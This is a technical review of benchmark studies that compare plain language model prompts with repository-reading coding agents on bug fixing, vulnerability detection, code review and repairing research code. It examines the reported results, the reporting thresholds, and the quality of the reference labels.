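Raju and colleagues' conclusion that current models can't handle single prompts of this length when fixing bugs across a repository is out of date for the newest models. In *SWE-GPU-Bench*, GPT-6-Astra solved 49.2% of tasks from a single prompt averaging 43,000 tokens, and all its edits could be applied. In *LongCodeBench*, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model at most lengths, produced usable edits on only 19.1% of the tasks it attempted. Formatting errors once accounted for much of the difference between plain models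 and agents, but they have nearly disappeared among the strongest models. The prompts in *SWE-GPU-Bench* had no filler, though, so the results don't show how well the newest models handle a million tokens of mostly irrelevant code.

### ChainVul and the masked repository

Comparisons of vulnerability detection avoid the problem of malformed patches, because the systems answer with a written report. *ChainVul* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports the most complete comparison in which both systems receive the same code. Its benchmark has 1,000 vulnerabilities, mostly in C and C++, each with the repository before and after the repair. Because of cost, most of the tests used a random sample of 300 vulnerabilities.

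The benchmark is based on the observation that the repaired function often does not contain the whole problem. In one example, a function requests memory for a list of messages and then uses it. The repair adds two lines to check that the request succeeded. The request can fail because a helper function in another file returns a null pointer (an address that points to nothing) when the requested size is zero. A model given only the repaired function lacks this information. Including every function that calls the repaired function or is called by it would add 67 functions, only one of which matters.

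Sun and colleagues extracted the relevant code for each vulnerability in four steps:

1. They collected the web pages, issues, commits and pull requests linked to the vulnerability's public record, and a language model summarised them.
2. Starting from the lines that the repair changed, a model wrote queries for Joern, a tool that analyses code without running it. The model used the results to decide what to look up next, until the collected code was enough to explain the vulnerability. A check against the source files removed any line that the model had made up.
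3. The model wrote down the conditions for the vulnerability, covering where the dangerous value comes from, how it moves through the program and where it does harm.
4. A program gathered the complete functions and definitions that contained the collected lines. Applying the repair to them produced the fixed version.

The resulting context was short, with a median of about 2,200 tokens, and included 97.4% of the key statements, those without which the vulnerability could not occur. For 59.7% of the vulnerabilities, it included code outside the parts that the repair changed. This is also oracle context, because the extraction used both the public record and the repair. But it is better than a list of changed files, because it includes code that the repair depends on but does not change.

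#### More code for the plain model

Sun and colleagues first compared plain models that saw only the changed parts with the same models given the fuller context. They used GPT-5.5, Qwen3.5-27B, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash with and without its thinking mode, in which it reasons before answering. For vulnerabilities where the fuller context added something, it raised F1 by 7.5 to 13.0 points and paired accuracy by 5.9 to 15.8 points. An evaluator who gives a plain model only the repaired function can therefore make an agent look better than it is, because the plain model starts with a handicap of this size that has nothing to do with the agent loop.

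The benefit depended on the type of vulnerability. The extra code helped GPT-5.5 more than average with errors such as using memory after the program has released it, which involve several operations that may be far apart. It helped less with incorrect calculations, which are usually visible in one place.

#### The same code for an agent

Sun and colleagues gave an agent the same code as a plain model by making a copy of the repository in which a placeholder replaced every line outside the relevant context. The agent's prompt listed where the visible code was, while the plain model's prompt contained the code itself. They compared this guided agent with the plain model using GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash without thinking, the strongest and weakest plain models.

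With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the agent's F1 was 11.7 points higher than the plain model's and its paired accuracy was 15.0 points higher. With GPT-5.5, the agent scored 0.5 to 1.4 points lower than the plain model on the two measures. Sun and colleagues conclude that a harness helps weaker models use the code they have and does little for stronger ones.

The paper gives no confidence intervals for these differences. On 300 samples, 1.4 points of paired accuracy is about four vulnerabilities, so the GPT-5.5 result is best treated as a tie. The 15-point difference for DeepSeek-V4-Flash is 45 vulnerabilities, too many for the choice of samples to explain.

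DeepSeek-V4-Flash ran without its thinking mode, so that gain may have come from the agent's reasoning between commands rather than from its use of tools. Reasoning alone helped a plain model on some of Härtel's tasks. Sun and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash as a plain model with thinking, and comparing the agent with that version would be a fairer test of the agent's loop.

The prompts also differed in other ways. Sun and colleagues ran both harnesses, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, in their default configurations to test them as users would find them. The experiment matched the code but not the prompts, so the 11.7 points measure the whole harness, including any general advice in its default instructions.

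The scoring adds some uncertainty. GPT-5.5 judged the reports, counting one as a detection only if it cited all the key statements and described the conditions correctly. In a check of 400 reports by plain models, its decisions agreed with human judgements for 78% of the reports by GPT-5.5 and 66% of those by DeepSeek-V4-Flash without thinking. Counting every report as a detection would have agreed for 58% and 56%. Using the human judgements instead did not change the ranking of the four plain models, but the check did not cover reports by agents. If agents write longer reports that cite more lines, they could score higher without finding more vulnerabilities.

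#### How much the agents found on their own

The same experiment can show whether agents have trouble finding code. Sun and colleagues compared standard agents, which had the unmasked repository, with the guided ones. Guidance improved the scores only marginally. On 100 human-annotated samples, the standard agents had read 95.6% of the key statements for vulnerabilities they detected and 87.2% for those they missed.

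Most of the misses therefore do not seem to be failures of search. Such failures could still be more common than the average of 87.2% suggests, because every key statement is necessary by definition. If each missed vulnerability had three key statements, agents could reach that average while overlooking one of the three in 38% of cases. The small benefit of guidance is stronger evidence, because it directly measures the effect on the answers.

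These figures are much higher than the line recall in *ContextBench*, but *ContextBench* counted the lines agents listed at the end, while *ChainVul* counted the statements they had opened. The relevant code in *ChainVul* is also short and close to the repaired function, so the results may not apply to bugs whose causes are spread across a large project.

A program with most of its lines masked can't run, so the guided agent could not test a suspicion by compiling the code or feeding it a bad input. Both systems can also infer from the mask that every visible line is relevant. The comparison stays fair because they get the same hint, but both may score higher than they would on real code.

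### Copying what the agent has read

An evaluator can also run the agent first, log everything its tools return and put the log into a plain model's prompt. The evaluator doesn't need to know the correct answer, and the method works for repositories of any size. In the `isEmpty` example, the plain model would get the diff, the search results and the code around the change. If it answered "no", the agent's advantage on that commit would have come from finding the code rather than from reading it in several steps.

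The plain model's call would cost about two cents at Claude Fable 5.2's prices, compared with nine for the agent without caching. The two-cent figure is misleading on its own because someone has to pay for the agent's search first.

The copied material can also reveal the agent's conclusions, because a log that narrows in on one function shows where the agent thought the problem was. The evaluator can reduce this hint by sorting the files alphabetically. The plain model will also lack any code that the agent needed but never opened, so both will probably fail for the same reason. If the log includes test results, the evaluator can measure how much they contribute by running the prompt with and without them.

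A plain model can do as well as an agent when both have the same files. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) asked models to predict the results of language model training runs, a different kind of task with the same structure. The average error was 0.101 for a single model call with the training code and records of related runs in its prompt, and 0.118 for an agent that could open the same files. Each condition had about 50 questions, so this is weak evidence that the single call was better, but there is no sign that working as an agent helped.

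Whichever design they choose, evaluators should list what still differs between the two systems. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) does this well. It compares how well an agent and a single call, both based on DeepSeek V4 Pro, write test inputs for programming problems. Both received the same objective, problem statement, reference solution and checklist, and both could submit 50 inputs. The study prints the prompts and states the remaining differences. Only the agent could run its inputs against the reference solution and revise them before submitting. A higher score for the agent would therefore suggest that feedback and revision helped, but it would not show how much each contributed.

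The agent can also receive oracle information. *ORACLE-SWE* (2026) adds it to the first prompt of SWE-agent, which keeps its tools and repository access. One of the five kinds of information is the list of existing tests that must still pass after the fix, with the command to run them. Adding the kinds separately and in combination shows which ones the agent has the most trouble finding for itself. The same method would improve the comparison in *SWE-GPU-Bench*, where only the plain model was given the list of files to change. If the agent also had that list, its lead over the plain model would no longer reflect the work of finding the files.

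## Comparisons in which only the agent can read the repository

Many evaluators give the plain model only a diff or a single function, let the agent search the repository, and compare the scores. Others test only plain models and gradually add context to the prompt. More code raised scores in some of these studies, made little difference in others and lowered scores in a few. Access to code does not fully explain these results, because the agents also often differed from the plain models in how readily they reported a problem.

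### More context in a code review prompt

A code reviewer reads a proposed change and comments on its problems. Kumar (2026), in *SWE-PRBench*, tested whether plain models do this better when the prompt contains more than the diff. The benchmark has 350 pull requests from 65 repositories, and its reference labels are the comments that human reviewers left on them. Kumar ran eight models on a sample of 100 pull requests in three settings. The prompts were frozen, so every model read the same text:

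| Setting | Contents | Meant to resemble | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The diff, a model-written summary of the changes and basic details of the pull request | An email notification | 2,000 |
| B | The same, plus code from around the changes and notes on how settings pass through the program | GitHub's web page for a pull request | 2,200 |
| C | The same as B, plus outlines of the tests | A reviewer with the repository open in an editor | 2,500 |

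None of the models had tools, even in setting C. They were instructed to report about four to six problems per pull request. GPT-5.2 then classified each comment as matching a human comment, reasonable but unmatched, or fabricated. The score runs from 0 to 1 and depends mainly on recall and precision, with deductions for fabricated and repetitive comments.

| Model | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
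| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.190 | 0.135 | 0.122 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.181 | 0.132 | 0.118 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.172 | 0.129 | 0.126 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.170 | 0.125 | 0.135 |
| GPT-4o | 0.134 | 0.110 | 0.090 |
| Mistral Small | 0.131 | 0.080 | 0.091 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.110 | 0.095 | 0.093 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.088 | 0.071 | 0.065 |

Every model scored lower in C than in A. Both Mistral models recovered slightly between B and C, so Kumar's description of the decline as monotonic is not quite right. The eight models averaged 0.147 in A, 0.110 in B and 0.105 in C, so nearly all the loss came with the first addition.

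Kumar also sorted the pull requests by where the evidence for a problem lies: in the changed lines, elsewhere in the same file, or in other files. The loss was concentrated in the second group, which Setting B should have helped with because it supplies the surrounding code. On that group, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 0.22 to 0.10 and DeepSeek V3 from 0.20 to 0.10. On problems visible in the changed lines, Sonnet went from 0.18 to 0.19 and DeepSeek from 0.21 to 0.19.

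Kumar attributes the decline to attention dilution, in which a model that receives changed and unchanged lines as one run of text can't reliably keep its attention on the changed ones. Kumar rules out length as the cause, because the longest prompts have only 500 more tokens than the shortest, and poor selection of the extra code, because a program chose it by analysing functions and imports.

The argument about length is convincing, but the one about selection is weaker. A program can correctly identify the code connected to a change and still pick code that is irrelevant to the problem, as the example from *ChainVul* showed. The extra code also came from the version before the change, so the prompt contained the old form of a function next to a diff that altered it, and a model could easily confuse the two. Marking every line as old, new or unchanged would test this, and Kumar suggests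 something similar for future work.

Kumar's specification allots 400 to 800 tokens to code from the changed files, but the prompts in setting B are only about 200 tokens longer than those in A. Part of the diff may have been cut to make room for the extra code, in which case the models saw less of the change they were reviewing.

It is also unclear how well the three groups separate problems by the context they need. Given little more than the diff, Sonnet scored higher on problems that supposedly depend on surrounding code (0.22) than on those visible in the changed lines (0.18). The score also combines several measures, so it can fall when a model fabricates more comments, even if the model finds just as many real problems.

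Kumar recommends giving models only the diff. That is reasonable advice for short prompts assembled in this way, but it has little bearing on agents, which can search the whole repository instead of relying on 2,500 tokens chosen in advance. The median pull request in the benchmark changes six files and the prompts include at most four, so even the diff is often missing files that an agent could have opened.

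### Agents that report fewer problems

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested agents in *AACR-Bench*, a benchmark of 200 pull requests from 50 projects in ten programming languages, with 1,505 reference comments. They ran five models inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with access to the repository. They also ran the same five as plain models, giving them one continuous block of the diff at a time. Every method received the pull request's title and description.

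| Model | Method | Comments per block | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Plain | 1.72 | 8.7% | 42.9% | 14.46 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Agent | 0.09 | 39.9% | 10.1% | 16.12 |
| GPT-5.2 | Plain | 2.35 | 7.0% | 47.1% | 12.19 |
| GPT-5.2 | Agent | 0.11 | 9.9% | 3.0% | 4.59 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Plain | 2.29 | 5.6% | 36.5% | 9.71 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Agent | 0.15 | 11.0% | 4.8% | 6.67 |
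| Qwen3-Coder 480B | Plain | 1.02 | 9.4% | 27.4% | 14.00 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | Agent | 0.10 | 15.3% | 4.4% | 6.82 |
| GLM-4.7 | Plain | 0.86 | 11.3% | 27.6% | 16.03 |
| GLM-4.7 | Agent | 0.14 | 11.5% | 4.7% | 6.69 |

Access to the repository seems to have raised Claude's F1 a little and lowered that of the other four models a lot. But the agents also wrote far fewer comments. GLM-4.7 wrote about a sixth as many comments as an agent as it did as a plain model, and the others wrote a tenth as many or fewer. Precision and recall imply that Claude made roughly 7,400 comments as a plain model, of which 645 matched a reference comment, and about 380 as an agent, of which 152 matched.

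#### The reporting threshold

Every reviewer, human or machine, has a reporting threshold, which is how sure they must be of a problem before they mention it. Suppose there are 40 reference comments, and a reviewer drafts 100 comments, 20 of which match. If the reviewer sends them all, precision is 20%, recall is 50% and F1 is 29. If the reviewer sends only the ten they are surest of, and six match, precision rises to 60%, recall drops to 15% and F1 drops to 24. The scores differ even though the reviewer read the same code and understood it equally well in both cases.

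In this study, the agent's prompt sets a much higher threshold for reporting problems than the plain model's. It includes the sentence "If you are not certain an issue is real, do not flag it." It also excludes style, general concerns about code quality and anything an automatic style checker would catch, and it requires a second agent to check each problem before it is reported. The plain model's prompt has no such restrictions and covers defects, security flaws, performance issues, and maintainability and readability problems. That last category accounts for 626 of the 1,505 reference comments, so the agent's instructions discouraged it from making many of the comments that would have earned it credit.

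The excluded categories explain only part of the difference. On code defects, which both prompts asked for, Claude's recall was 46.4% as a plain model and 17.1% as an agent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents develop tunnel vision, in which focused searching makes them overlook other problems. That may happen, but an instruction to report nothing when in doubt would produce the same pattern.

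The agents made fewer comments than the plain models, and a rough calculation shows whether they also chose better ones. A random 380 of the 7,400 comments Claude made as a plain model would have included about 33 matches. As an agent it had 152, so it was much better than chance at choosing what to report. GPT-5.2 made about 455 comments as an agent and had 45 matches, compared with 32 expected from a random selection. GLM-4.7 had 71 matches as an agent, compared with 70 expected, so its agent's comments were no more likely to match than a random sample of those it wrote without the repository.

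Claude's 152 matches still do not show how much access to the repository helped. A plain model with the same cautious instructions would also beat a random selection, because it would drop the comments it was least sure of. The simplest remedy would be to give both systems matching prompts. Alternatively, an evaluator could ask both systems to rate their confidence in each comment, then compare precision on the same number of each system's most confident comments.

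Whether the agent's caution is a drawback depends on who reads the reviews. Claude made about 37 comments per pull request as a plain model and about two as an agent. Many developers would prefer fewer comments, although the two methods have nearly equal F1 scores.

#### Retrieved snippets

Zhang and colleagues also kept the plain model's prompt and added three code snippets from the repository. This comes closer to measuring the effect of repository access, because the instructions stayed the same. When a second model chose the snippets by similarity of meaning, the change in F1 ranged from −1.0 to +0.4 points.

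The paper also tests BM25's word matching and reports large effects for some models. However, the BM25 rows in its main table appear to be assigned to the wrong models, because they do not agree with its breakdown of recall. When the rows are reassigned to fit that breakdown, BM25 changes F1 by at most 0.7 points in either direction.

The snippets made little difference, which is unsurprising because they were often useless. For a change to a PHP file, for example, BM25 retrieved a grammar rule from a translation file, the fragment `function()` and the number 33319.

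### Comments that need the wider code

Software engineers marked how much context each reference comment requires. By their count, 754 need only the block of changes, 518 need the rest of the file and 233 need other files or the description of the pull request. An agent should have its clearest advantage on the last group. These are the recall figures, in percent:

| Model | Block, plain | Block, agent | File, plain | File, agent | Repository, plain | Repository, agent |
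|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 45.8 | 12.0 | 40.5 | 16.8 | 38.6 | 13.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.7 | 3.2 | 43.8 | 2.5 | 42.9 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 39.3 | 4.3 | 32.4 | 4.6 | 36.9 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 33.8 | 4.5 | 22.6 | 5.2 | 17.6 | 5.9 |
| GLM-4.7 | 31.4 | 6.5 | 24.9 | 6.0 | 21.0 | 4.4 |

The plain models generally found fewer of the comments that need more context. Zhang and colleagues report the opposite trend for agents, but the numbers are small. DeepSeek's rise from 4.3% to 8.0% amounts to about nine comments in the last group. GLM-4.7's recall fell, and GPT-5.2's hardly changed. The agents' figures are also less reliable than the plain models'. Claude's figures average 13.9% when weighted by group size, but its overall recall was 10.1%, so the breakdown probably leaves out some reference comments.

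A more puzzling result is that plain GPT-5.2 found 42.9% of the comments that need the wider repository, which it could not see. The matching method may explain this. A comment counts as a match if it overlaps the reference comment's lines and raises the same concern. A model that sees only the diff could therefore match by guessing that a value might be missing or that other code might need updating, while a careful reviewer would open the other files to check. A guess earns the same credit as a verified problem, so the measure undervalues the checking that repository access makes possible.

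Only 391 of the reference comments came from the original human reviews. Six models, including all five that Zhang and colleagues later tested, wrote the other 1,114 using Claude Code and an internal review system, and engineers confirmed that these were valid. Since one model wrote 1,027 of the comments, a model can earn credit for repeating its own earlier comment, while the others lose credit for not making it. A valid comment also counts as an error if nobody had added it to the reference set, so the low precision figures don't mean that over 90% of some models' comments were wrong.

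### Vulnerability detectors that flag almost everything

Thresholds matter just as much when the answer is yes or no. Yildiz, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLMs and LLM-based Agents in Practical Vulnerability Detection for Code Repositories*, introduced a test set called JitVul. It has 879 vulnerable functions from PrimeVul, each paired with its repaired version. They compared three methods:

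- The plain model saw only the function.
- A second version of the plain model also saw five functions that call it or that it calls, chosen by textual similarity.
- The agent could list the callers and the called functions, and read any of their definitions.

Each method ran with a basic prompt, with an instruction to reason step by step, with ten pairs of worked examples, and with both additions. These are the results for GPT-4o, with F1 first and paired accuracy second:

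| Prompt | Function only | Five related functions added | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 66.0 / 1.0 | 63.3 / 1.0 | 57.8 / 17.6 |
| Step by step | 62.2 / 15.0 | 62.6 / 18.7 | 58.1 / 19.1 |
| Examples | 62.8 / 4.4 | 62.0 / 2.4 | 56.4 / 18.9 |
| Both | 64.4 / 17.6 | 61.1 / 18.8 | 52.6 / 18.9 |

Both forms of the plain model beat the agent on F1 with every prompt, but the agent had the highest paired accuracy each time. The results with the basic prompt show why the two measures give different rankings. Given only the function, GPT-4o flagged nearly every function as vulnerable. Flagging all of them would give an F1 of 67 on a balanced set, and GPT-4o scored close to that, but it told the vulnerable and repaired versions apart in only 1% of pairs.

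Yildiz and colleagues conclude that the agents are better at capturing what makes code vulnerable, because they can look up related functions when they need them. The paired scores alone do not establish this. For any system:

correct pairs − reversed pairs = share of vulnerable functions flagged − share of repaired functions flagged

Here "correct pairs" and "reversed pairs" are shares of all pairs. Pairs in which the system flags both versions add equally to the two shares on the right and cancel out. Yildiz and colleagues report a precision of around 50% for all the methods, so each method flagged about as many repaired functions as vulnerable ones. Because the set is balanced, the right side is then close to zero. The agents therefore gained nearly as many reversed pairs as correct ones.

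An agent that flags less often can raise its paired accuracy without getting better at recognising vulnerabilities. The highest paired accuracy in the study was 20.2%, from GPT-4o-mini as an agent with examples, which is below the 25% that tossing a coin for each function would average. Agents may still have a small real advantage, since "around 50%" allows for a difference of a few points.

Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model in the study, often failed to follow the required format as an agent, and the harness then recorded "not vulnerable". With the basic prompt, its F1 fell from 58.1 as a plain model to 9.1 as an agent. But its paired accuracy rose from 0.8% to 4.2%, because it no longer flagged both versions of most functions.

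Much of the apparent advantage of GPT-4o's agent comes from the prompt. The agent's format requires it to write down a thought before each action, even with the basic prompt. When the plain model could also reason, its paired accuracy rose from 1.0% to 15.0%. Adding examples raised it to 17.6%, the same as the agent's score with the basic prompt. GPT-4o-mini's best score was still higher as an agent (20.2%) than as a plain model (11.8%).

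Adding five related functions had no consistent effect. With GPT-4o, the change in paired accuracy ranged from −2.1 to +3.6 points, and with GPT-4o-mini, the score fell with three of the four prompts. Textual similarity is a crude way to choose functions, and choosing them for their relevance to the vulnerability might have given different results. Functions chosen that way helped plain models in *ChainVul*.

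One of the study's examples shows how hard it is to attribute an agent's better result to repository access. A function received the name of a data source over the network and opened the source without checking whether the name was a web address. The repair added that check. Plain GPT-4o flagged both versions for an unrelated memory error. The agent read the function's caller, flagged the original and cleared the repaired version. But the added check is inside the function, so the plain model was also given the decisive lines. The agent also gave only a loosely related category for the flaw, and paired accuracy does not depend on the stated reason.

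*From LLMs to Agents* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on identifying whether a code change fixed a vulnerability. On average, the agents wrongly flagged 14.1% of unrelated changes, compared with 22.6% for plain models, but they had a lower F1 (47.1 against 52.3). The agents' tools returned only the diff and information about the commit, so access to a repository can't explain these differences.

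Both security studies tested old models. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini date from 2024, and GPT-5, the newest in either study, came out in August 2025. Their scores are weak evidence of how well current systems detect vulnerabilities, but the arithmetic of flagging applies to any model.

### Repairing research code

Agents had a much clearer advantage in repairing broken research code. In *Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science*, Shah, Hopfgartner and Bleier (2026) took five published studies whose R code ran correctly and introduced errors to make 130 broken versions. A repair counted as successful only if the script ran to the end and reproduced the original results.

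The models working from prompts received one of three amounts of context:

- The minimal prompt had the broken script and the error log.
- The medium prompt added the text of the published paper.
- The full prompt added the study's other scripts and more detailed instructions.

A program ran each corrected script and sent any new error log back to the model, for up to five rounds. These models too could learn from the results of running the code, so they were not strictly plain models, but they could not choose what to read or run.

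More context helped most with the hardest errors, in which functions or whole blocks of analysis were missing. On these, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 42.9% with the minimal prompt to 71.4% with the full one, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 59.2% to 73.5%. To replace a missing function, a model needs to know what the function should compute, and it can find this in the paper and the other scripts. On the simplest errors, such as a wrong file path, Qwen3-Coder repaired 52.9% of cases regardless of how much context it had.

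Shah and colleagues then ran Qwen3-Coder in two agents, OpenCode and Claude Code, which worked directly in a container, an isolated copy of the computing environment. The agents could inspect files, edit them and rerun the analysis for up to 20 minutes. The table compares their success rates with those of the same model given the full prompt:

| Errors | Full prompt | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
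| Simple, such as wrong paths and missing packages | 52.9% | 81.5% | 96.3% |
| Intermediate, such as missing variables and outdated packages | 55.3% | 76.9% | 91.7% |
| Structural, such as missing functions | 54.2% | 69.2% | 82.1% |

The agents' lead was largest on the simplest errors, at 28.6 points for OpenCode and 43.4 for Claude Code. This makes sense if the missing information was a file's location, which the paper and the other scripts may not contain but an agent can find by listing the folder. The leads shrank to 15.0 and 27.9 points on structural errors, for which the full prompt supplied much of what was needed.

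The two agents also differed from each other by 13 to 15 points, even though they used the same model and had the same access. Changing the harness therefore affected structural errors about as much as moving from the full prompt to OpenCode.

Several other differences favoured the agents. They could make as many attempts as fitted into 20 minutes. Their container also held the correct results, for a final check after the script ran. Shah and colleagues monitored the logs and saw no agent open the results early, but an agent that found a mismatch at the end could have gone back and tried again. A model working from prompts got new feedback only when the script failed to run. The two workflows may also have covered different cases, since no single number of cases could produce all the percentages in the table's first row. These problems make the exact size of the gap uncertain, but they seem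 unlikely to account for a 43-point lead on wrong paths and missing packages.

### The same tools in different models

Access to a repository is of little use to a model that searches badly. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering RepoQA-Agent based on Reinforcement Learning Driven by Monte-carlo Tree Search*, tested six models on questions about software projects, taken from GitHub issues. The models answered with no code from the repository, with snippets chosen by BM25, or in a loop with tools for searching and reading files. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for completeness:

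| Model | No code | Retrieved snippets | Search tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.825 | 0.805 | 0.873 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.706 | 0.753 | 0.780 |
| GPT-4o | 0.748 | 0.755 | 0.726 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.654 | 0.665 | 0.611 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.539 | 0.599 | 0.553 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.544 | 0.593 | 0.528 |

The search tools raised the scores of three models and lowered those of the other three. Li and colleagues had removed most of the questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not answer with the tools, which should have favoured the tools. They suggest that the lower scores arose because weaker models search ineffectively and fill their context with irrelevant code. Model size does not fully explain the results, since the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scored slightly higher with the tools and the 32-billion-parameter one scored lower.

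They then trained Qwen3-8B to use the tools, rewarding it for complete answers and successful searches. Its score in the loop rose from 0.528 to 0.631, above its earlier scores with no code and with retrieved snippets. The 0.631 somewhat overstates the result because it comes from the best of several checkpoints, and a later one scored 0.578. Still, only the model had changed, not the tools or the repository. An access effect measured with one model may therefore have the opposite sign with another, or with the same model after more training.

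### When access helps, does nothing or harms

Access helps most when the answer depends on a specific fact that the prompt lacks and the agent can easily look up. File paths in the broken R scripts are the best example, and the same applies to Fattha and colleagues' task of predicting which files a fix will change. Sometimes the prompt can supply the missing information without an agent. When GPT-4o had no description of what a missing function should do, adding the paper and the other scripts to its prompt raised its success rate by 28.5 points.

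Repository access adds little when the prompt already contains the deciding evidence. This was the case for Härtel's commits, whose messages usually identified the kind of change, and for the JitVul example in which the repair was visible in the function. Access also does not help when the extra material is irrelevant, as most of the snippets were in Zhang and colleagues' code reviews. A null result of this second kind is evidence against the method of selecting code, and the repository may still have contained something useful.

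Extra context can lower scores if the model confuses it with the code under review, which is a plausible explanation for Kumar's results. Tools can lower scores if the model can't operate them, as with Llama 3.1 8B on JitVul, or searches poorly, as Qwen3-8B did before its training. This should happen less often with current models, which are much better at using tools.

The effect can differ even within one study that uses a single reviewing model. When Luo and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol the full development record, its recall rose by 6.8 points on GPT-5.5's code in GitHub Copilot's harness and fell by 1.1 points on its own code in Codex. The average gain describes neither case well, so evaluators should report the result for each combination of coding model and harness.

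Other apparent gains and losses come from the reporting threshold. In the code reviews, Claude's precision more than quadrupled when it worked as an agent, while its recall fell by three-quarters. On JitVul, GPT-4o with the basic prompt lost 8 points of F1 as an agent but gained 17 points of paired accuracy. Either result could be called a success or a failure, depending on the measure. Before attributing such a change to the repository, an evaluator should check how often each system reported a problem and whether the prompts asked for the same degree of certainty.

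## Labels made with less information than the agent has

The measures described so far all treat the reference labels as correct. That can put an agent at a disadvantage, because it may know more about an item than the person who labelled it. The argument has four steps:

1. A person or program made each label from a limited body of evidence, such as a commit message.
2. An agent that can search the repository may see evidence that the labeller did not.
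3. For some items, this evidence changes the correct answer.
4. The evaluator counts agreement with the label, so the agent loses a point on those items for being right.

For example, the `isEmpty` commit is labeled "bug fix", but its diff shows a cleanup. The fourth step follows from the definition of accuracy. The second and third need checking for each dataset, because an agent may never open the code that decides the label, and the extra code often supports the existing label.

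Suppose annotators label 100 items from snippets and would change 20 of the labels if they saw the repository:

| System | Score with the original labels | Score with the corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect reader of the repository | 80 | 100 |
| A model that follows the snippet | 100 | 80 |

The evaluator would report a 20-point lead for a model that is really 20 points behind. In general, correcting a share e of the labels changes each system's score by at most e, and the difference between two systems by at most 2e. If 3% of the labels are doubtful, correcting them could reverse a four-point lead but not a ten-point lead.

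The reverse also happens, when a correct label depends on code that the plain model never gets. Suppose that for 40 of 100 items, the snippet fits "vulnerable" and "safe" equally well. A plain model that gets the other 60 right will get about 20 more by guessing, for an average score of 80, while an agent that reads the repository and makes no mistakes scores 100. This 20-point gap comes from the difference in access and isn't evidence that the plain model reasons badly about code, because nobody could do better on average with only the snippet.

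### What the label is supposed to mean

One objection is that the label may define the task. A researcher might want to classify commits by what programmers said they were doing. The commit message then determines the correct label, and an agent that relies on the diff is doing a different task. Härtel asks for the "maintenance intent" of a commit in the prompt, and a programmer's own words are good evidence of intent. An evaluator can test this objection by showing the diff to the annotator. If the annotator keeps the label, it describes the message, and the evaluator should state that in the guidelines. The annotator lacked necessary evidence the first time if seeing the diff changes the label.

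Blaming the labels can also excuse real errors. Even in Härtel's review of 100 disagreements, the systems were clearly wrong in 17. An evaluator who says an agent was right and the label wrong should therefore be able to show that the agent read the deciding code and based its answer on it. An annotator who has seen neither the label nor the agent's answer should also reach the same conclusion as the agent.

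### Judging a function on its own

Vulnerability datasets usually label a function as vulnerable if a commit that repaired a vulnerability changed it. These labels use information from the repair, which the tested system does not see, but often nobody has checked whether each function was actually vulnerable.

In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) surveyed 81 papers on detecting vulnerabilities with machine learning and found that in 88% of them the task was to decide whether a single function contains a flaw. They then took 100 functions labelled vulnerable from each of three popular datasets. Two researchers independently read the repair and any public report, with up to 15 minutes to decide on each function. They agreed on 82% of the functions and resolved the rest by discussion. Only 39 of the BigVul functions, 47 from Devign and 65 from DiverseVul were actually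 vulnerable.

Many of the mislabeled functions had changed only because a repair elsewhere required it. For example, if the repaired function needs a new argument for the size of a buffer, every function that calls it has to change too. Other mislabeled functions had only cosmetic edits. More than half of the wrong Devign labels came from commits that were not security fixes.

All 151 of the functions that were actually vulnerable depended on something outside the function, usually another function or the arguments it received. One divides by a number that its caller supplies and crashes if the number is zero. Without seeing the callers, a reader can't tell whether they rule out zero. Risse and colleagues also examined 90 functions labelled secure and, for 82 of them, were able to invent a surrounding program that made the function vulnerable.

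Their standard is strict, though. A missing check is evidence of a flaw even if a careful caller might make it harmless, so a model that sees only the function can often do better than guess. Careless callers are also easy to invent, and the 82 functions don't show how often real callers are careless. Sun and colleagues used a looser standard in *ChainVul*, where a call needed no further explanation if the called function's name made its behaviour clear. By that standard, the repaired functions were enough for about 40% of the vulnerabilities.

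Choosing repairs that change only one function, as PrimeVul's makers tried to do, does not solve the problem. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) describes a repair that looks like a routine safety check unless the reader knows what other parts of the program may be doing at the same time.

Published detectors score surprisingly well if most functions don't contain the answer. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier using only how many times each word appears in a function. Its F1 on BigVul was 86, compared with 96 for the best published detector, and on Devign it was 62, compared with 68. On DiverseVul it was only 11, compared with 48. A high score on BigVul or Devign is therefore weak evidence that a system understood the code, although these results don't prove that the published detectors rely on vocabulary.

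### Supplying the missing code

In *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested how models perform when given the missing context. They collected 2,000 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions, together with the called functions, types and global variables relevant to each flaw. They ran 13 models on 400 of the pairs.

In one pair, the original function stored a message's length in a variable that was too small, and the repair enlarged the variable. GPT-4o, given only the repaired function, wrongly flagged a memory request as one that might fail and return a null pointer. The standard C function can do that, but the project's own version, `erealloc`, ends the program if the request fails. The mistake is understandable because GPT-4o's input did not include the definition of `erealloc`. An agent could have looked it up, so the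 same mistake by an agent would be a real error.

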